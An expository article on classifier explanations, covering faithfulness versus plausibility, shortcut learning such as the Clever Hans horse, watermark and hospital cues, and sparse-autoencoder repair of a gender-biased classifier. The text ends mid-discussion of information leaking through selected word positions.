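# Whether an explanation of a classifier's correct prediction must give the real reasons for it

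## What a classifier predicts, why it predicts it, and what an explanation says

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, naturalists use them to name the bird in a photograph, and websites use them to find comments that break their rules. Most current classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect correctly labeled inputs, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, which is spread over thousands or billions of numbers, so a person who wants to know why the program gave a particular answer usually needs an explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as the information that the model provides to the user. When the answer is correct, it is not obvious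 that this information has to include the real causes of the answer.

### From an input to a label

A hypothetical classifier moderates comments on a website. It outputs a coarse category for every comment, either "allowed" or "breaks the rules". For a comment that breaks the rules, it also outputs a fine category that names the rule, such as "threat" or "insult". One user posts "@sam Keep posting, damn it, and I will find where you live."

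The program splits the text into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, combines these lists into one score per label. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "breaks the rules" and 0.5 for "allowed". A standard formula, the softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving 7.39 and 1.65, and divides each result by their sum. This gives 0.82 and 0.18, which the program treats as probabilities. The prediction is usually the label with the highest probability (Camburu, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). When an input can have several labels, developers set a cut-off instead. For example, the system in *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (2026) predicts every label whose probability exceeds 0.5.

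A threat is one way of breaking the rules, so the labels form a hierarchy, with general classes at the top and detailed ones beneath. *Leveraging Taxonomy and LLMs for Improved Multimodal Hierarchical Classification* (2025) distinguishes flat, local and global ways of building a classifier for such a hierarchy. A flat classifier chooses directly among the most detailed labels, and its choice determines the coarse category. A local design trains a separate classifier at each branching point, so one can determine whether the comment breaks the rules before another picks the rule. A global design uses a single classifier for the whole hierarchy. The choice of design matters for explanation because a local design that works from the top down flags the comment before it computes the label "threat", so that label cannot have caused the flag.

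Real moderation systems are much like the invented one. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, on request, a list of the categories violated. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes an Alibaba model with 28 fine categories under nine broad headings. Its "hate speech" heading covers both "threats and intimidation" and "abusive curses".

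### Counting right answers

Developers test a classifier on inputs that it did not meet in training and whose labels they already know. Suppose the test for the moderation classifier holds 100 comments, with these results:

| True label | Predicted "allowed" | Predicted "insult" | Predicted "threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed (80 comments) | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| Insult (15 comments) | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Threat (5 comments) | 0 | 4 | 1 |

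Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, which here is (78 + 12 + 1) / 100, or 0.91. This seems high, even though the program recognised only one threat in five.

The classifier scores lower on macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of comments given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of comments in the class that get the label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For threats, precision is 1 out of 1 and recall is 1 out of 5, so F1 is 0.33. F1 is 0.73 for insults and 0.97 for allowed comments. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.68, so threats get a third of the weight although they make up a twentieth of the comments.

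Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, points out that some researchers use "macro F1" for a different formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes and then combines the two averages. This formula gives 0.75 on the table above. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5.

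The usual argument for macro-F1 is that some classes are rare. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, in detecting sexist posts and sorting them into kinds. Only 16 of the 970 sexist posts in their test set were threats of harm, so a system that never output that label could still have sorted the posts with over 98 percent accuracy.

Merging insults and threats back into "breaks the rules" raises the invented classifier's accuracy to 0.95 and its macro-F1 to 0.92. The classifier correctly flagged 17 of the 20 rule-breaking comments, but gave 4 of those 17 the wrong rule. Neither measure shows what in the comments produced the labels. Two classifiers could have identical numbers in the table even if one responds to threatening phrases and the other to something that merely tends to accompany them.

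### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several ways to compute one. A method can mask a word and measure how much the output changes, calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word, or fit a simpler model that imitates the classifier on inputs close to the comment. Many methods also aim for attributions that sum to the model's output on the real input minus its output on a blank one. If the moderation classifier gives the comment to @sam 0.82 and an empty comment 0.10, the attributions should sum to 0.72, with perhaps 0.40 for "find where you live", 0.20 for "damn" and 0.12 for the rest.

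A rationale picks out part of the input as the basis of the prediction and need not attach any numbers. One strict version requires a set of words that would produce the same prediction alone, with no word that could be removed. Attributions and rationales can disagree even when both are accurate, as Camburu shows with an imaginary program that scores film reviews. The program checks for "very good", "nice" and "good", in that order, and returns 0.9, 0.7 or 0.6 for the first one it finds, or 0 if it finds none. On "The movie was good, it was actually nice" it returns 0.7. The rationale is "nice", because that word alone is enough to produce the score. A Shapley attribution averages what each word adds over all the orders in which the words could be added. It gives "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, because "good" adds 0.6 when it comes before "nice" and nothing when it comes after. The rationale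 identifies the word that was enough, while the attribution measures each word's average contribution, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will misunderstand the role of "good".

Some explanations use concepts, meaning properties that people can name. A concept bottleneck model first computes concepts from the input and then predicts the label from them. For example, a moderation model might estimate whether a text "addresses a particular person" and "announces harm", then use those estimates to predict the label "threat". Other methods leave the classifier unchanged and measure how much a concept the user chooses matters to its output.

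Written reasons are free text, such as "The comment threatens to track someone down." They can come before the label or after it. In its reasoning mode, the NVIDIA model writes a short chain of reasoning and then the verdict. YuFeng-XGuard takes its verdict from the first piece of text it generates and can then add an explanation if an operator wants one. The text may also have a different origin from the label. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a moderation model to output critiques alongside its verdicts and presents these critiques as insight into the model's decision process. But the critiques used for training were written by other models, which were given the content, the correct label and instructions to explain that label. Such training can teach a model to write sensibly about a comment, but it doesn't guarantee that the text describes how the model arrived at its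 own label.

Fine-grained categories can also serve as reasons. Kirk and colleagues offer them as a remedy for yes-or-no detection, which in their view gives no clear explanation of "why something is sexist". A label such as "threat" tells a user which rule to look up, but it describes the comment and can be true even if something else produced the verdict. The label is also another prediction that can be wrong, and agreement on the coarse category does not guarantee agreement on the fine one. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three language models sort training examples into categories of harm and kept an example only if at least two chose the same category. They therefore discarded a prompt that all three called unsafe if each chose a different category. The filter removed 4.8 percent of the examples generated for finance, medicine and law.

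Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them for a finished classifier. They do not change the predictions, but they may misdescribe them. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. If a moderation program consisted of a short list of phrases with points, and flagged any comment that reached seven points, the list would be both the model and its explanation. In mixed designs, one part of a network selects a few words and another part predicts from those words alone. Training the parts together can improve or worsen the classifier's performance. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weights some words of its input more heavily than others. Researchers had taken the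 weights for readable reasons, but later work cast doubt on that.

### Four questions about one prediction

A person can ask whether a classifier's label is correct and, separately, whether the model's reasons for it are good. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the title phrase only for a model whose learned rules generalise well and agree with what experts know. An explanation of a prediction is faithful if it accurately reports the model's reasons, whether good or bad, and plausible if people find it convincing.

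Suppose the website forbids threats but permits swearing and mentions of other users. Rule-breaking comments in the training data often contained an "@" name or a swear word, so the classifier may have learned either one as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the label is about. Except where noted in the table, the comment is the one to @sam and the verdict is "breaks the rules: threat".

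| What produced the verdict | Explanation shown | Label correct? | Good reason? | Faithful? | Convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "find where you live" | Highlights "find where you live" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "@sam" | Highlights "@sam" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "@sam" | "The comment threatens to track someone down." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "damn" | Highlights "damn" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, to readers who take swearing for aggression |
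| "find where you live" | Highlights "and" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "find where you live", but the fine category is "insult" | Highlights "find where you live" | Coarse yes, fine no | Yes, for the coarse category | Yes | Yes, for the coarse category |
| "find where you live", in "I will find where you live and bring soup" | Highlights "find where you live" | No | Yes: fair evidence of a threat, though misleading here | Yes | Yes |

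The explanation that highlights "@sam" is accurate, though it looks broken, because the fault lies in the classifier. Ross and colleagues built a controlled version of this case. They put a grey patch in a corner of each image in a well-known set of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. Their network got 99.6 percent of the training images right but only 55 percent of the test images, compared with 96 percent of test images when there were no patches. Two attribution methods pointed to the patch, so a person looking at the explanations could have spotted the problem. Because the experimenters had planted the patch themselves, they knew where a true explanation should point, which nobody knows with ordinary data.

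The written reason is more awkward because it is true of the comment, and the fine category "threat" is also correct. A moderator who checked the explanation against the comment would find nothing wrong with it. But it falsely suggests that the threat led the classifier to flag the comment. The classifier would have flagged a birthday greeting to @sam on the same grounds. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) describes the extreme case as an explanation that convinces people but cites factors entirely irrelevant to the prediction.

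Labelled test data can show whether the predicted label is correct, and a survey can show whether people find the explanation convincing, but neither reveals the model's reasons. Judging whether those reasons are good requires knowing what they are, which takes either a faithful explanation or some other way of seeing how the model works.

Whether an explanation of a correct prediction must give the real reasons is therefore two questions. One is whether the explanation must match the model's reasons, whatever they are, and the other is whether those reasons must be good. Someone who cares only that the explanation is accurate can accept the highlighted "@sam" but will object to the highlighted "and". Someone who cares only that the classifier responds to the right things will have the opposite reaction. The two problems also need different fixes. A developer can replace the sentence about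 tracking someone down with an accurate highlight in an afternoon, but the classifier will still flag people for writing "@sam".

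## What makes a reason for a correct prediction the wrong one

Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, is the best-known case of right answers given for a bad reason. He appeared to read, count and do sums, tapping his answers with a forefoot. He was responding to cues from his trainer, Mr. von Osten, who believed in the horse's abilities and did not know he was giving any cues.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing whether the horse could still answer correctly when the questioner didn't know the answer. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98 percent of tests if the questioner had seen the card and in 8 percent if nobody had. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans heard both. He got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the totals.

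The other control varied whether Hans could see the questioner. When he wore large blinders, he answered 6 percent of problems correctly with the questioner out of sight and 89 percent with the questioner in view. Earlier tests with smaller blinders were less clear, because Hans might have glimpsed the questioner in many of them. He answered correctly in 72 percent of those doubtful tests, so anyone who assumed he couldn't see the questioner in them would have concluded that he didn't need to.

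After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, which cued Hans to start tapping. They jerked their heads up a little when he reached the right number, which cued him to stop. Once Pfungst knew this, he could get any answer he liked. For example, he asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and got 14.

In an ordinary performance, Clever Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer, so he would have tapped the same number whether he was doing arithmetic or watching the questioner's head. More performances like this could not have shown which he was doing, so Pfungst had to create conditions in which the two would give different answers. Machine learning researchers have since used the horse's name for models that rely on unintended cues, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

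### A definition with two halves

Ross and colleagues define the right reasons as rules that generalize well and agree with what experts know. Hans's rule, which was to watch the questioner's head, met neither condition. It failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight, and people who can add don't do it that way.

A rule can conform to expert knowledge and still generalize poorly. Suppose experienced moderators list the phrases they think mark a threat. A classifier that matches comments against this list will miss most threats on a site whose users threaten each other in different slang. A rule can also work well on new data and make no sense to any expert. A claim that a rule generalizes well must specify the data it generalizes to, because a rule may work on new images from the same collection but fail on images from another hospital, which are a harder test.

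Accuracy may not determine which rule a model learns. Ross and colleagues made tiny images, five pixels by five, in two classes. In one class, the four corners always shared a color and the three middle pixels of the top row always differed in color. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule is enough to classify every image correctly. On every run, the network learned the corner rule unless the experimenters penalized it during training for relying on the corners, in which case it used the top row. Neither rule is a mistake, because the experimenters built both into the classes. So a rule isn't wrong just because another is equally accurate. Calling it wrong requires a further objection, and there are at least four.

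| Complaint about the reason | What is wrong with it | Invented example from comment moderation |
|---|---|---|
| It fails under distribution shift | It stops predicting the label when the data in use differ from the data in training or testing | "@" names accompany rule-breaking until the site starts adding one to every reply |
| It has nothing to do with what the label means | It accompanies the label only because of how someone collected the data | A stray space that the export software left after every flagged comment |
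| It is not permitted | A law or policy forbids its use, however well it predicts | Dialect words that reveal the writer's ethnic group |
| Experts would not use it | A competent person doing the same job would not rely on it | A note showing that a moderator has already warned the writer |

The same reason can be open to several objections, and in documented cases it usually is. Each objection needs its own evidence. New data can show that a classifier relying on the reason fails when the data distribution shifts, but no amount of data can show that the reason is forbidden.

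### Copyright tags and meaningless pixels

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a neural network and a classifier that used an older technique, Fisher vectors. Both did well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. A feature attribution showed that the neural network's prediction of "horse" rested on the horse and rider. For the older classifier, the attribution on some photographs fell mostly on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Cutting it out weakened the older classifier's prediction considerably but barely affected the network's. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

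The photographs came from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often carried a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organizers and users of the collection overlooked this for years. The watermark has nothing to do with what "horse" means. A classifier that relied on it would also fail on photographs where horses and watermarks don't occur together, but testing could not show this because the test photographs came from the same source and had the same watermarks.

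Most of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have relied on something else for those. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the attributions by similarity and found four strategies: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and wooden hurdles or other surroundings of horseback riding. "Right for the wrong reasons" therefore describes single predictions better than a whole classifier. The hurdles are a borderline case, because they are real evidence that a horse is nearby, but a person who can see the horse doesn't need them. The neural network also relied on an irrelevant feature. It recognized some airplanes by the plain blue padding that the developers had added at the edges of the images to make them square.

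A person can see and name a tag, but in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues found networks that gave confident, correct answers from scattered pixels in which people could see almost nothing. They took small photographs in ten classes from the CIFAR-10 dataset and blanked out pixels step by step, keeping those that best preserved the network's confidence. One network classified 95.2 percent of the whole test images correctly, and 94.8 percent of the same images with 95 percent of the pixels blanked out. Four people who classified a sample of the reduced images averaged 19.2 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

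These patterns held beyond the training images. New networks trained only on the reduced images did almost as well on reduced test images as ordinary networks do on whole ones. The rule therefore generalizes by the usual test, but no expert would use it, so it meets one half of the definition by Ross and colleagues and not the other.

The finding has limits, because pixels that are enough to produce a verdict may not be the ones that produced it when the network saw the whole image. And because a network that had seen the whole image chose which pixels to keep, the choice itself may reveal the answer to the next network. The experiment does show that a model can get a high test score for very odd reasons. Carter and colleagues draw the uncomfortable conclusion that if a model does rely on such pixels, a faithful explanation of it has to look like nonsense.

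### Hospitals, drains and wires

The complaints are harder to separate in medical imaging, because the suspect feature is often real evidence. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of X-rays from one system and 1.2 percent from the other. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, for which guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave 0.861. A network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

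Another network could tell which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. This proves that the X-rays contained that information, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues came closer to proving that by drawing training samples in which the hospitals differed only in how common pneumonia was. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed tenfold, its performance improved at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

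A doctor who knew that a third of one hospital's X-rays showed pneumonia would be right to take that into account. The objection to the network doing the same is that its job was to report what the X-ray shows, and a radiologist who had only recognized the hospital would not have done that job.

Chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, raise the same difficulty. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The drain is closely tied to the diagnosis and might predict it in any hospital, but it is useless as a reason for the diagnosis because whoever inserted it already knew the lung had collapsed. Current general-purpose models use similar cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts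 used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, was among the concepts that mattered most when researchers asked one such model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays.

The hospital problem also persists in models newer than the 2018 networks. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten models that turn tissue images into lists of numbers for other programs to use in diagnosis. For each image, they took the 50 others with the most similar numbers, counted how many showed the same cancer type, and divided by how many came from the same medical center. A ratio above 1 means that the numbers reflect biology more than medical center. Only one model exceeded 1, at 1.2.

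When a simple classifier built on the pathology model Phikon-v2 named the wrong cancer, the most similar image of that wrong cancer came from the same medical center as the patient's image more than 95 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. The same classifier design uses the same kind of similarity to reach correct answers, so some of those probably depend partly on the center too. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a later comparison of 20 models that found none fully robust to the medical center, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found none uniformly robust.

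### Right answers about missing pictures

Researchers can test models that accept both pictures and text more bluntly, by leaving out the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with four leading models of late 2025 and six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen before, it beat all the leading models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The small model had only the wording of the questions and options to go on, so its correct answers were not based on the condition of the patients' lungs.

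The percentages need careful interpretation because many of the questions are multiple choice and can be answered correctly by guessing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models 4,751 questions without their images. For 46 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The figure was 61 percent for multiple-choice questions, below the 70 percent that five independent guessers would have reached. It was 17.5 percent for open-ended questions, where guessing rarely succeeds.

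Much also depends on the benchmark. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos removed. The model passed 67 at least once in three attempts but only 4 in all three, which looks like luck.

Some answers given without the picture are still well founded. *KMMMU* (2026), which presents a Korean benchmark, examines 60 questions that a model answered correctly from the text alone. In some of them, the text already contained the decisive facts and the picture added almost nothing. Relying on the text is then a good reason for the answer, and any fault lies with a question that is presented as a test of vision.

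Asadi and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in the argument, which is that a model that can do without the picture may still use it when it is there. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the training. Two copies of a model trained on the same pictures for the same reward, but one copy also received captions that contained the answers. That copy got 97 to 99 percent of its training answers right. On a later test with pictures alone, its score had risen by 0.120, compared with 0.323 for the copy trained without captions. Anyone who looked only at the captioned copy's training record would have thought it had learned to use the pictures.

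### Two classifiers with identical outputs

In 2024 the AI researcher Samuel Marks posed a pure form of this problem. Two classifiers give the same label to every input in the available data, but only one does so for the intended reason. Someone has to choose between them without labeled examples on which they would disagree. This rules out Pfungst's solution, a test that separates the two explanations, so the evidence has to come from inside the classifiers.

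In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so a rule about gender would fit as well as a rule about profession. To see which rule the classifier had learned, the researchers tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a pure gender detector would score 100 percent for gender and 50 percent for profession. The classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, scored 87.4 percent for gender and 61.9 percent for profession, which shows that it had mostly learned gender.

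The researchers then tried to detect and correct this without the balanced set. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. The hope is that each entry, called a feature, corresponds to something recognizable, such as female pronouns. They identified the 67 features that most affected the classifier's output and read samples of text that activated each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, mostly because they tracked gender, and set those 55 to zero. They then retrained the last step of the classifier on the original lopsided biographies.

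| Classifier, tested on the balanced set | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first trained | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| For comparison, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier predicted profession as well as one trained on balanced data, although it was never trained on labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The repair depended on human judgement about which features were relevant to the task. People could use the autoencoders to find that a feature tracked female pronouns, but they had to decide for themselves that pronouns shouldn't affect the prediction.

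On the balanced set, gender looks like a wrong reason because it leads to errors. *Sparse Feature Circuits* instead objects to such signals because they are unintended, even when they predict well. Of the four complaints, perfect accuracy does least to answer "not permitted". If every nurse in a country were a woman and every professor a man, predicting profession from gender would never produce a mistake there, but an employer barred from considering gender would still violate the ban by doing so.

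Error rates measure how much the gender rule hurts accuracy when the link between gender and profession changes. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) used the same collection of biographies and reversed that link at test time. Ordinary training gave 43.35 percent accuracy, worse than a coin toss. A method that looks for rules that hold across different training sets gave 78.78 percent. But that method needs the link to vary in strength between the sets (it was 99 percent in one and 80 percent in the other), and in Marks's problem the link never varies.

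### What later work found about the method

Gender is easy to spot in a text sample. Marks expected the inspection step to fail on a harder pair of classifiers, one that detects true statements and one that detects statements that well-informed people believe. The texts that activate the two kinds of feature would look much the same to a human reader.

Later results on the method are mixed. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography experiment with more specialized autoencoders and reported gains of 1.7 percent in profession accuracy and 12.5 percent for the worst group. *SAEBench* (2025) turned the procedure into an automatic test of how well an autoencoder separates concepts. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against that test and reports that, at standard settings, two of four autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. This result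 counts against the benchmark more than against the original experiment, which measured success by accuracy on real labels.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built autoencoders with some parts frozen at, or held close to, random values, and these did about as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on a measure of how interpretable the features are, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model through them. On artificial data with a realistic mix of common and rare features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. A feature with a sensible-looking description may therefore not be a real component of the model's reasoning. This worry applies less to the biography result, because switching off the "gender" features did make the classifier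 stop tracking gender.

Sparse autoencoders may not be necessary for identifying spurious correlations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods did this about as well. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that autoencoders were worse than linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, at detecting harmful intent in users' requests under distribution shift. Partly for that reason, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. However, a probe has to learn from labeled examples of whatever it detects, so someone must already suspect that gender plays a role before a probe can find it.

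## Faithful explanations and convincing explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should judge how faithful an explanation is separately from how plausible, or convincing, it is. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of every number inside a model would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If users were instead asked how they would have decided the case, and their answers were handed back as the explanation, they would find it perfectly plausible even though it has nothing to do with the model.

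### Why people cannot mark the explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out testing explanations by asking people whether they are right. To compare an explanation with a model's reasoning, a person would already have to understand that reasoning, and would then not need the explanation. People instead compare the explanation with how they would have solved the problem, so their ratings measure plausibility. For the same reason, nobody can write correct explanations for a model to learn from.

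An experiment by Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, suggests how badly human markers could misjudge explanations. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then blanked out the questions. The model gave the same answer as before in 64 percent of all cases, and in 68.4 percent of the cases it had originally got right. People need the question, so they would expect an explanation to point to it, but a faithful explanation of many of these answers might leave it out.

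Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude the correct labels from the test. A method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a test that uses the correct label brings in assumptions about what the model should have done. Suppose the moderation classifier flags "Happy birthday, @sam!" because of the "@". A faithful explanation highlights "@sam". A test that rewarded words supporting the correct label, "allowed", would give a higher score for highlighting "Happy birthday", which did not affect the prediction.

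An explanation can also help people do their jobs without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions. In the invented test of 100 comments, the classifier got the coarse category right 95 times, so a moderator who reversed the verdict whenever the highlights fell on punctuation would get all 100 right. But the highlights help only by signaling when the verdict is wrong, which a red light could do as well. Because the system picks the words and punctuation marks at random, they don't show why the classifier decided as it did, and a developer who tried to fix its supposed reliance on punctuation would be wasting time.

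Real systems need not be this extreme. Any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' results.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Without human judges, researchers need another standard for evaluating explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests depend on three assumptions. They describe these assumptions without endorsing them, and each has counterexamples.

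One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues object that many sorting algorithms work quite differently but return the same list.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a similar case in neural networks. They trained small networks to add numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle. Some of these used what the researchers call the Clock algorithm, which adds the two numbers' angles. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers and the line through the circle's center and that midpoint. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the line gives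 the answer. When the researchers reduced one network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula.

A defender of the assumption could reply that the two kinds of network don't make quite the same predictions. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the center and the line is hard to identify, so a Pizza network gives the right answer a lower score. That reply doesn't work for the sorting procedures. A different reply comes from *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), which argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of one more abstract procedure. In this procedure, groups of neurons each narrow the answer to a rough set of candidates, and the network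 picks the number that best fits all the sets. If so, whether two networks reason alike depends on the level of detail, and an explanation can be right at one level and wrong at another.

Another assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers apply this by rewording an input slightly. If the prediction stays the same but the explanation changes a lot, they conclude that the explanation is unfaithful.

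Ju and colleagues tested this with a model that selects about a fifth of the words in a sentence from a film review, then judges from those words alone whether the sentence is favorable. They replaced 10 percent of the words with near-synonyms, searching for versions that kept the verdict but changed the selection as much as possible. For 31.8 percent of the sentences, they found a version whose selected words shared none with the original selection, even counting synonyms as the same word. These are worst cases from a deliberate search, and a fifth of a short sentence is only a few words. Still, the model reached the same verdict on nearly the same sentence from quite different words. Agreement between two verdicts is also weak evidence when only two are possible, because random verdicts would match half the time.

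The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Feature attributions depend on it, as do tests that delete the top-scoring words to see whether the prediction changes. Ju and colleagues quote a phrase from an online review, "used to be my favorite", which is a simple counterexample. "Favorite" is praise on its own but part of a complaint after "used to be". Its contribution depends on the other words, so scoring each word separately can't fully describe their combined effect.

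An explanation may therefore fail a test built on one of these assumptions because the assumption is wrong. Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem in 2026, partly because different tests rest on different assumptions.

### Models built to be readable

Some researchers avoid the problem by using models that need no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that only these models come with faithful explanations. Rudin writes that explanations added to a finished model "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the model and nobody would need the original.

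Rudin's main example is software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal record but not race, which is correlated with both. A second model built to explain one of these could match its predictions fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." The judge and the defendant would get a false explanation of the prediction. Rudin prefers a model with three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes. These rules explain each prediction, and Rudin reports that the model is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that needs more than 130 inputs.

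The example is stronger than the general argument. An explanation can leave out most of what a model computes without being false, for example by highlighting the phrase that determined the prediction. The rule about race is false, not just incomplete, because it names a cause the model did not use.

Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about attention was a reply to Rudin. They want explanations from readable models to pass the same tests as any others. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, explain why attention weights can mislead. The weighting step is easy to read, but earlier steps have already mixed information from different words. A high weight on "damn" may therefore reflect something the network picked up from "find where you live". Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put very little attention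 on "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions.

The two sides are partly talking about different models. A person can read every step of a three-rule list, but a network with one readable step still has many unreadable ones.

### Selecting words and then predicting from them

Some mixed designs use a selector to pick a few words and a predictor that receives only those words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows that the resulting rationale can mislead people, even though this design seems to guarantee that it is faithful.

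The selector reads the whole text, so it can determine the label and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it might select words near the beginning for "allowed" and words near the end for "breaks the rules". The predictor could then get the label from the words' positions alone. To test whether positions could reveal the label, Jacovi and Goldberg gave another classifier the positions of the selected words without the words themselves. On film reviews with two possible verdicts, it matched one model's verdict 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On news stories with four topics, it scored 41 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For a design that trains the selector and predictor separately, it scored 54 percent on the reviews and 35 percent on the news stories. The positions contain information about the label, but the experiment can't show that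 the predictor used it.

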